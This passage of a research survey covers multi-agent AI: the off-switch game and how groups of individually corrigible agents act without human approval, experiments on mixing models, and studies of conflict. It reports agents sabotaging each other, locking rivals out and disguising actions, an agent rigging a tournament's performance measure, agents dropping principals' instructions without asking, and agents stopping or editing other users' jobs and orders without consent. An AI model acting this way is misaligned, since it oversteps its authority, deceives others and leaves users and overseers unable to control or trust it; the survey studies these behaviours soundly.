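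A group can also escape human control without forming one agent or intending anything of the kind. An AI system is *corrigible* if it allows people to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. The standard model of this is the off-switch game, in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. An agent that is unsure whether its action would do good has a reason to wait, because the person can block the action if it is harmful. The reason weakens if the agent is confident or if the person makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

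|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how erratic the person's decisions are. With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits as long as its expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider two such agents together, each running one advertising campaign under a marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, and the total value is the average of the two campaigns' values, weighted by those shares. All parties receive the same true payoff, but each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. The table shows the payoffs the agents expect, with the first agent's listed before the second's.

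| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are individually corrigible. But if the second agent acts, the first does better by acting (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18), and the second likewise prefers to act if the first does. Even if the second waits, the first does better by acting. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is therefore that both launch their campaigns without asking. Each agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent believes would lose money.

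The two agents have the same principal and the same true payoff, so they belong on the same-objective side of the table of models and objectives. They differ in their beliefs. Models with different training might well disagree this way, but so might two copies of the same model that have read different files.

A group of individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible even when the agents have identical beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values, and that it can fail to carry over otherwise. Suppose both agents expect each action to be worth 0.4, with σ and β still at 1, and acting together brings a bonus of 0.15. Each agent would wait if the other were off, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if the other acts, an agent's own action adds 0.55 to the group's value,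 which is above the limit, so it acts too. Both agents acting is therefore a stable outcome, which makes the group incorrigible by Agrawal and colleagues' definition.

An earlier draft of the same work includes a case where the AI systems have different principals. Two countries' systems detect a threat to undersea cables, and each can act or wait for its government. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects of the other. Agrawal and colleagues count the pair as incorrigible because both systems might act. Their model has the agents choose simultaneously and without communicating, and they note that communication could help agents settle on waiting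 or let them mislead each other.

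## Experiments on capability: when mixing models helps

A bee colony with many fathers keeps a steadier temperature because its workers do not all react alike. Researchers have looked for a similar gain in AI by putting one question to several models and combining their answers. In nearly all of these experiments, the agents share the objective of producing a correct answer or one that a judge likes. The results therefore show what a team can gain from mixing models when its members have no conflicting objectives.

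### How many independent judgements a group contains

Combining answers helps when the members' errors cancel out. Suppose three models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the team goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two are right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or about 78 per cent of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time and the extra models add nothing.

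Most groups fall somewhere in between, and a standard formula from statistics gives their effective size. Let n members each estimate some number with the same error variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows that the group is worth

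m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. Sixteen agents at ρ = 0.8 count as 16/13, or about 1.2. Two agents at ρ = 0.2 count as 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Adding more agents to the first group would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8.

These correlations are illustrative, and nobody measured them in real models. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates and only a rough guide to votes. It also assumes that all members are equally accurate, which matters a great deal. Take a team with one model that is right 90 per cent of the time and two that are right 60 per cent of the time. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

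0.9 × 0.6² + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

so the team would do better to ignore its two weaker members.

### Six models, or the best model six times

The dispute over mixing began with *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method that arranges models in layers. In the first layer, several models, called proposers, answer a question independently. Each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own. After one or more such rounds, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final answer.

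Wang and colleagues used six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in three layers. They tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 user instructions. A version of GPT-4 judges each answer against a reference answer, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the system wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The mixture scored 65.1 per cent, compared with 57.5 for GPT-4o, then the leading model, and 51.3 for the best of the mixture's six models.

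To test whether variety was responsible, Wang and colleagues also ran a two-layer version, which scored 61.3 with one proposal from each of six models and 56.7 with six proposals from one model. Another comparison in the same paper weakens this evidence for variety. When a single model supplied the proposals, the score depended heavily on which model it was, and the best, WizardLM, reached 63.8, higher than the six-model team. The 56.7 matches the result for Qwen1.5-110B, so the test of variety seems to have compared six models with one middling proposer.

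In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew all the proposals from the best model, a method they call Self-MoA. The proposals still differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, combining six answers from WizardLM scored 65.7, compared with 59.1 for combining answers from six different models and 53.1 for WizardLM alone.

Even this team contained two models, because Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer from WizardLM's proposals. The experiment therefore compares one good source of proposals with six sources of uneven quality. When Li and colleagues used the same model for both jobs, repeated sampling still helped, though by less. The scores of two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 76.7 to 78.5 and from 72.4 to 75.0.

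A second experiment used three small models, one specialising in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. Li and colleagues compared 13 mixed teams of six proposers with six answers from whichever model was best at each test. The general-knowledge model wrote the final answer for every team in the table.

| Accuracy (%) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning about code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
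|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, answering once | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixed teams | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the best single model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On code and mathematics, even the best mixed team did worse than the specialist answering once by itself. This was partly because the aggregator is poor at mathematics. Six answers from the mathematics specialist became less accurate after passing through it.

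Picking the right specialist for repeated sampling requires knowing what kind of question will come next, which a real user might not know. Li and colleagues therefore also scored the teams on all three tests together. Six answers from the best all-round model averaged 59.7 per cent, and two of the 13 mixed teams did better, by 0.35 points at most. So mixing can be a reasonable precaution when the questions are unpredictable, but the gain was tiny.

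### Blending answers or picking one

Both studies mainly used a model to blend the proposals into a new answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) suggests that this blending is why the studies reached different conclusions about variety. A mixed team's answers vary more in quality, so its best answer may be excellent, but the team benefits only if it can recognise and keep that answer.

The team with accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent shows how much this can matter. By majority vote it is right 79 per cent of the time. Now suppose it has a perfect judge, who picks a correct answer whenever any member gives one. The team then fails only when all three are wrong, and its accuracy is

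1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.984

Three copies of the best model that always made the same mistakes would be right 90 per cent of the time, whether they voted or a perfect judge chose among their answers. The mixed team therefore does worse than the copies with voting and better with a perfect judge.

Maryanskyy turns this into a threshold. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the expected quality of the best one, and μ the quality of the best single model. Let s measure the selector, from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for always choosing the best. If the quality of the chosen answer is sO + (1 − s)M, the mixed team beats the best model when

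s > (μ − M)/(O − M)

Suppose the best model scores 80, the team's answers average 70, and the best answer in each set averages 85. To match the best model, the selector has to capture 10/15, or two-thirds, of the gap between a random answer and the best one. Maryanskyy's pilot study put this threshold at about 0.57.

The main experiment used much newer models on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction, ethics and summarising. Each team had three members, drawn from Anthropic's Claude Opus and cheaper Claude Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI judges compared the team's final answer with one from Opus working alone, so a win rate of 0.50 means the team did only as well as Opus.

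| Team | How it reached one answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Judges picked | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Members voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Another model blended | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Judges picked | 0.93 | 0.73 |

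The original win rates are probably too high, because the same judges picked the winning answers and scored them. With two independent judges, the ranking of the methods stayed almost the same, but the mixed team's lead over Opus shrank by nearly two-thirds. Maryanskyy left a third independent judge out of the main estimate because it scored 99.6 per cent of comparisons as ties.

The original judges also disagreed. Two came from the same developers as members of the mixed team, and AI judges can share preferences and errors with the models they assess. The third, DeepSeek-V3p2, had no such connection and gave the mixed team a win rate of 0.60 and three copies of Opus 0.62, so mixing brought no advantage under that judge.

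The strong result for the team with Haiku is surprising because Haiku replaced a much stronger model. Maryanskyy suggests that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. The comparison was unplanned, and the swap also changed the number of developers whose models were on the team, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

Maryanskyy's hypothesis for reconciling the earlier studies fits them poorly. Wang and colleagues also compared blending with picking and found that blending worked clearly better. Their blended answers were far better than any member's, although the theory predicts that blending leaves a team at about its average. Maryanskyy proposes that several rounds of refinement helped Mixture-of-Agents, but its two-layer version, with only one round of blending, had the same advantage.

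The choice of aggregator might explain more. In Maryanskyy's experiment, the answers were blended by Claude Sonnet, which is a tier below Opus in Anthropic's range. An aggregator weaker than the models it reads can make good answers worse, as the general-knowledge model did with mathematics. Nobody has yet varied the aggregator's strength and the team's composition in the same experiment, which would be needed to settle the question.

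### Two agents against sixteen

Agents can also read one another's answers and argue before they decide. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five such methods with four models on nine benchmarks. All the debaters in a team ran on the same model. The researchers compared each method with a single model told to reason step by step. No debate method did better in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and one never did. Taking several answers from one model and choosing the most common usually beat both approaches.

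Zhang and colleagues suspected that the debaters were too similar. In their remedy, Heter-MAD, the only change is that an agent uses a model picked at random from a pool each time it responds. They report that this improved every debate method they tried. But same-model debate was easy to beat, and a mixed debate could beat it and still do worse than repeated answers from the best model in the pool.

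Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, varied both the number of agents and how they differed. They used three open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), all very small by 2026 standards, and seven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Teams of two to sixteen agents either voted or debated for four rounds. Some teams used different models, and some gave each agent a different persona, an instruction to answer as, say, an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

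Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3 per cent by voting and 65.5 per cent after debate. The table gives the smallest team that did at least as well.

| How the agents differed | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 8 | 12 |
| Model only | 4 | 4 |
| Model and persona | 2 | 2 |

The headline claim that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones comes from the last row, where the agents had different personas as well as different models. When only the models differed, it took four agents to match the sixteen. The score for identical agents is also an average over teams built on each of the three models, including the weakest, whereas someone choosing a model for a uniform team would pick the best.

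Yang and colleagues give enough detail on one benchmark, Formal Logic, to compare a mixed team with the best uniform team of the same size. All the agents in the table had personas.

| Agents | Mixed team minus best uniform team, voting | Mixed team minus best uniform team, debating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.2 points | −0.8 points |
| 4 | −1.6 | +8.7 |
| 8 | +3.2 | +14.3 |
| 12 | +4.0 | +11.9 |
| 16 | −0.8 | +4.8 |

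Mixing models helped a lot in debate and very little in voting. The scores differ by multiples of about 0.8 points, which implies a test of roughly 126 questions, so the largest gap in the voting column is five questions. Debate lowered the scores of most uniform Qwen and Llama teams, though it raised those of the weaker Mistral teams. Sixteen Llama agents, for example, scored 54.8 per cent by voting and 39.7 per cent after debating. At every team size, the best uniform team that voted did better than the best one that debated. On this benchmark, mixing mostly helped by preventing losses from debate that teams could also have avoided by voting.

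Yang and colleagues explain their results with a theory of diminishing returns. If each independent source of evidence removes a fraction α of the remaining uncertainty, K sources leave (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty. When α is one half, the second source removes a quarter of the original uncertainty and the fifth removes about 3 per cent. Agents that reason alike do not count as separate sources. In the experiments, teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, and teams of varied agents at about eight.

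To estimate K, the researchers turned each agent's written reasoning into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how many different directions the vectors point in. The estimate is 1 if all the texts are alike and n if they are all unrelated. On ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, voting teams of identical agents averaged 1.20. Using different models raised this to 1.25, and using different personas raised it to 1.35. But different models improved accuracy by 2.5 points, while different personas improved it by only 0.2. Personas seem to change how a model writes more than they change which questions it gets wrong.

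### Different models for different jobs

A mixed team can also give each model the job it does best. In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on five jobs in multi-agent systems: answering questions, revising answers, combining answers, planning and evaluating. They ran the tests in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance, with more than 1.7 million evaluations in all.

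No model was best at everything, and larger models were not always better. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 79.2 at revising code, while one with 72 billion scored 77.3. A model trained for medicine was best at combining answers to medical questions.

Ye and colleagues then replaced the single model in existing multi-agent systems with whichever model had done best at each job, keeping the prompts and structure unchanged. With ordinary chat models, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by up to 8.4 per cent.

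The gains were much larger when the team could also include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one system's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent and another's from 40 to 63 per cent. AIME sets 30 problems a year, so the first system solved 15 problems instead of 6. These are the most favourable results from a larger set. The reasoning models' strength alone does not explain them, because teams made up only of reasoning models often did worse than teams of chat models. This suggests that the division of labour mattered.

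Assigning models to jobs doesn't require models from many developers. The ranking of chat models has a top three for each combination of job and field, and Qwen models took 55 of those 75 places. A team assembled this way could consist largely of one developer's models, differing in size and specialisation. The team would still be mixed, but its members might share much of their training data.

### What large groups of one model achieve

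Uniform groups can divide labour too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The company started 45 agents with the same model and the same prompt. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum for coordination. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each was valid and new.

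The agents started out identical, but they built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Their differences came from the files they had read and the notes they had exchanged, so some useful variety can arise among agents with the same weights.

With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. The two searches were not alike, so these counts are not directly comparable.

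| | Coordinating group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens (word fragments) generated | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Finds per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Where the agents looked | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned parts of the core code |

The group generated about four times as much text as the separate agents, and it kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so a longer run would have produced a larger total. It could also choose where to look, and about half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the core code. In the core code alone, it found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, and the separate agents found 9 that the group missed.

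The choice of model also seems to have mattered. A coordinating group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 vulnerabilities, though this figure too depends on how long the group ran. Anthropic did not test a mixed group, so the experiment cannot show whether combining several developers' models would have uncovered more.

A vulnerability search suits a large group because when one agent misses something, it does not ruin another agent's work. Anthropic also tried a task in which the parts have to fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. All the agents in a group used the same model. Some groups received only an instruction to form teams, others received a list of roles, and others had a chief executive agent that handed out assignments. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad.

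The groups differed more in how they handled shared code. Agents change the project by submitting pull requests, which take effect once someone merges them. As groups grew, the share of pull requests that were merged fell, and it fell steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes.

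Every group consisted of copies of a single model, so shared weights cannot explain why some groups coordinated well and others badly. Copies of Opus 4.6 shared an origin and a task but still interfered with one another's work. Their similarity even caused some problems, such as many agents independently choosing the same name for their part of the project. At least in building software, cohesion depends on a skill that newer models have more of.

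### When mixing pays

Mixing is most promising when the members are about equally good, make different mistakes, and have a reliable way to choose among their answers. Li and colleagues measured the first two factors against each other using about 70 sets of proposers on each of their three benchmarks. They fitted the equation

t = αq + βd + γ

where t is the team's accuracy, q the average accuracy of its proposers and d the variety of their answers. To make q and d comparable, they measured both in standard deviations. An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a gain of 2.6 points on general knowledge, 4.5 on code and 4.7 on mathematics. The same increase in variety went with gains of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Variety is worth having, but on these tests a team that gives up much quality to get it will usually lose.

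The same study shows that a small gap in quality can turn a gain into a loss. Li and colleagues first blended 30 answers from Qwen2-7B to general-knowledge questions, then tried adding a second model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as good as Qwen2-7B on this test, raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding the code specialist, which is about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

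Mixing equally strong models doesn't guarantee a gain, however. In another test with the same pair, three answers from each model scored 70.7 per cent, between the scores for six answers from Qwen (69.0) and six from Llama (71.3).

It is harder to establish whether models make different mistakes. Maryanskyy offers indirect evidence from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In 57,477 comparisons, people declared a tie 34.9 per cent of the time when the models belonged to the same family and 28.8 per cent when they did not. A tie means only that someone found two answers equally good, not that they contain the same errors. Still, the small gap suggests that choosing a different developer adds only modest variety.

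Models of comparable strength that make different mistakes may also be hard to find. As models approach perfect accuracy on a task, there are fewer questions on which one could correct another. A much weaker model will often disagree with a stronger one, but the stronger model will usually be right.

Models in a group do not need to be as close in strength when their answers can be checked reliably and with little compute. If a program can test whether a piece of code works, a weak model's failed attempts only waste compute, and the model helps whenever it solves a problem that the others failed. Repeated attempts by a single model also benefit from such a check, so the reason to add a second model is that it may solve problems the first would fail however often it tried.

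## Experiments on conflict: different models or different objectives

Agents that share an objective can still get in one another's way, as the copies of Opus 4.6 did when they tried to build a game together, but they have no reason to do so deliberately. Deliberate conflict could come from different models or different objectives. If shared weights discourage conflict the way shared genes do among relatives, agents should turn on one another when their models differ. If conflict depends on objectives instead, even copies of one model should fight when their instructions conflict.

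### Three copies, three languages

In August 2026, Anthropic gave copies of the same model conflicting instructions, prompted by similar behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers started three instances, each on its own virtual machine. They told all three to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine, but gave each a different target language. At the start, none of the instances knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

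With every model, the agents started fighting. They quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They locked each other out, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if an agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. When agents on Opus 4.8 or the two Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

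In many of the truces, agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologised in written notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. But in some runs with the Mythos models, the truce came only after one agent had won by force and later given up its control.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a tournament, which the fastest version of the program would win. In one tournament, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up on their own instructions. The agents had agreed among themselves which instructions to drop, without asking anyone who had issued them.

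The experiment shows that shared weights do not prevent conflict between agents with incompatible instructions. It has no control group of three agents with the same target language, but the game-building groups are a rough substitute. Those agents were also copies of one model, and Anthropic describes clumsiness among them but not sabotage. The conflicting instructions therefore probably caused the fighting.

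The agents might have shown more restraint if they had known from the start that their rivals were copies of themselves. Cooperation based on similarity, as in the threshold game and the experiments with similarity scores, requires a player to have some information about how alike the players are, and an agent that doesn't know it has rivals lacks that information.

Without a mixed group, the experiment also can't show whether different models would have fought more. A simple calculation suggests what a comparison would have to allow for. Suppose that each agent accepts a truce independently with probability p. Three copies of Mythos 5 then reach one 98 per cent of the time if p is about 0.993. Replace one copy with a model that accepts only half the time, and the rate becomes

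0.993² × 0.5 ≈ 0.49

The mixed group is much less peaceful, but only because it includes a model that is worse at making peace. Three copies of that model would reach a truce 12.5 per cent of the time. Mixing itself does harm only if a mixed group does worse than we would predict from how its members behave among copies of themselves.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Few people give agents orders as incompatible as these. More often they want different things from a limited resource and could reach a sensible compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios of this kind in four settings. In each, they compared a team, where every user had their own agent and the agents could communicate, with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The 74 scenarios from three of the settings make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

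| Setting | Measure of success | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a budget of AI tokens | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
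| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Personal assistants arrange a group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

In every setting, the teams did worse than a single instance that served everyone. The agents in each team served different people but all ran on the same model, so the study did not test mixed-model teams.

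A coordinator has two advantages over a team that could explain the gap. It has no divided loyalties, and it reads every request in a single context, while a team has to pass information around. The clinic results help to separate these two effects. In half of the clinic scenarios, each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over two to five calls, so different agents could hold different pieces.

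| Successful bookings (%) | All facts in one call, team | All facts in one call, coordinator | Scattered facts, team | Scattered facts, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

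For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts widened the gap from 4 points to almost 36. The patients competed no more than before, so most of that loss must come from moving information between agents. Opus 5's gap, by contrast, barely changed. In 80 per cent of the cases it missed with scattered facts, some agent held all the relevant facts by the end. Its agents often booked the patient on a later day because they would not move a routine appointment to make room.

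The personal assistants failed largely because of timing. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed it. But only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs had the message in that agent's context when it acted. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Claude teams had failed, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. Letting only a designated lead check out made almost no difference.

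The other settings needed different remedies. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to settle for offering urgent patients an alternative, to act on facts that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. For the token budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the merge queue, agents needed to know the release manager's order of priorities, and Sonnet 5's agents also needed an instruction to drop the last item. Teams with a lead and this information reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. These results show that agents can work together well while each still serves its own user. They leave open whether a well-instructed team would beat a well-instructed coordinator,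 because the coordinators had none of the extra instructions.

Some of the agents' behaviour looks like conflict. In the token-budget setting, agents could stop or shrink other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent or notice 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether a job's owner had consented, and nobody checked its verdicts against human judgements. The comparison calls for some caution because it favours Claude and the researchers worked within an Anthropic programme.

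Such interference usually coincided with a better score for the group. Stopping someone's unimportant job frees tokens for an important one, much as a bee that eats another worker's egg can make the colony more productive. But the user whose job was stopped is left without their work and never agreed to the interference.

The personal assistants interfered even more often. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent edited the shared order against the user's request, for example by removing the item the user had requested. In one run, Sonnet 5 agents made 519 such edits. House rules against changing another person's items helped the teams honour more requests, but agents still made over 90 per cent of the harmful edits to other people's items before any message from the owner's agent.

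Most members of large teams did nothing. As token-budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. An agent that never acts does not work against others, so a group with little conflict is not necessarily cohesive.

### Telling a model that it is playing against itself

Researchers can test whether identity matters by keeping the same players and changing only what they believe about each other. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) does this with a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each point contributed therefore returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the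 other player gains 0.8.

The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model in some games that it was playing "another AI agent", and in others, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also instructed each player to prioritise collective welfare, to maximise its own points, or just to follow the rules. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same instruction.

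| Change in contribution (points out of 10) | Both collective | Both neutral | Both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| First study: Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 |
| First study: Llama 4 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| First study: Qwen3 | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Second study: GPT-4o | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Second study: Sonnet 4 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Second study: Llama 4 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
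| Second study: Qwen3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models became more generous toward a supposed copy. The theory of similarity-based cooperation offers a reason. If b is again the probability that the other player will make the same change, an extra point returns 0.8 directly and 0.8b through the other player. It pays for itself when

0.8(1 + b) ≥ 1

or b ≥ 0.25. A selfish player that expects its copy to reason as it does could easily believe that b is higher than this. The 20 rounds also give even unlike players a motive to cooperate, since each can punish the other later.

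The drop among collective players is harder to explain. A player trying to maximize total points should contribute everything no matter who it plays, because each point in the pool becomes 1.6. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been guarding against defection, but this is a guess because the models seldom commented on playing themselves.

The second study suggests that the first study's results are fragile. Long and Teplica had noticed that Sonnet 4 sometimes expressed suspicion of the constant reminders about whom it was playing, and in one game objected to the seventh reminder. They therefore reworded the instructions, removed the reminders and stopped asking for reasoning before each move. The largest effect in any pairing fell from 4.2 points to 1.3, and the effect on selfish Llama 4 and Qwen3 players changed direction. The weaker effect could mean that the models had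 been reasoning about their similarity and no longer had the reasoning step, or that they had been reacting to reminders they no longer received. The researchers made all the changes at once, so the results fit either explanation.

Every opponent in the first two studies was really a different model. A third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the same instruction. Collective Sonnet 4 players gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves, and collective Llama 4 players gave up to 1.5 more, the opposite of the first study's result. Selfish Qwen3 players also gave more, selfish Llama 4 players gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Moving from two players to four changes the incentives, because each point returns only 0.4 to its contributor, and a selfish player would need b to be at least 0.5 to avoid losing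 points by contributing.

A belief about identity can evidently change how a model plays, but whether it helps or hurts cooperation depends on the model, the instruction and the wording. No study compared four copies with four different models in the same game, so the experiments don't show whether real copies cooperate better than a real mixture.

### Different models in one conversation

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared mixed and uniform groups on the same task. The agents used a group chat to plan a project, usually a food-delivery app with a €50,000 budget and a three-month deadline. The instructions gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and a list of the others, but no roles. The mixed groups had seven working models from four developers and an eighth that could only return error messages because its host had withdrawn it. The uniform groups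 had eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

Two AI judges labelled 13,786 messages from 208 runs for behaviours such as leading, agreeing, making small talk and discussing technical design. El Kandoussi compared the agents' behaviour profiles with cosine similarity, which here is 1 when two agents show the same mix of behaviours and 0 when they have none in common.

| Group | Average similarity between members |
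|---|---|
| Seven models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Seven models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Seven models, no instructions about who is present | 0.89 |
| Eight copies of one model, neutral names | 0.85 |

Copies behaved more alike than different models did. But when El Kandoussi removed the two lines of instructions, seven different models resembled one another as much as the copies had. Different training can make a group's behaviour more varied, but in this experiment a small change in the prompt determined whether any variety appeared.

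Showing agents the models' real names made the members of a mixed group behave more alike. They all talked more about technical matters, and led and agreed less. El Kandoussi reports that no model gained dominance, though one might expect names to split the group into camps if models treated their own kind as allies. However, an agent can also learn a model's developer and size from a label such as "GPT-OSS 120B", and the experiment cannot separate the effects of that information from those of kinship.

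The members also covered for the model that had failed. In the basic version of the experiment, they noted its absence eight times, took over its tasks twice and redistributed them three times, across 6 of 21 runs. That is modest evidence of cooperation in a mixed group with a common task. El Kandoussi did not measure conflict or the quality of the plans. He also used only one model for the uniform groups, so it is unclear how alike the copies of other models would be.

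How different two models are may depend little on who made them. Several models can start from the same base but go through different *post-training*, the later stage of development in which a developer turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions or reasons at length. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training matters more than model family.

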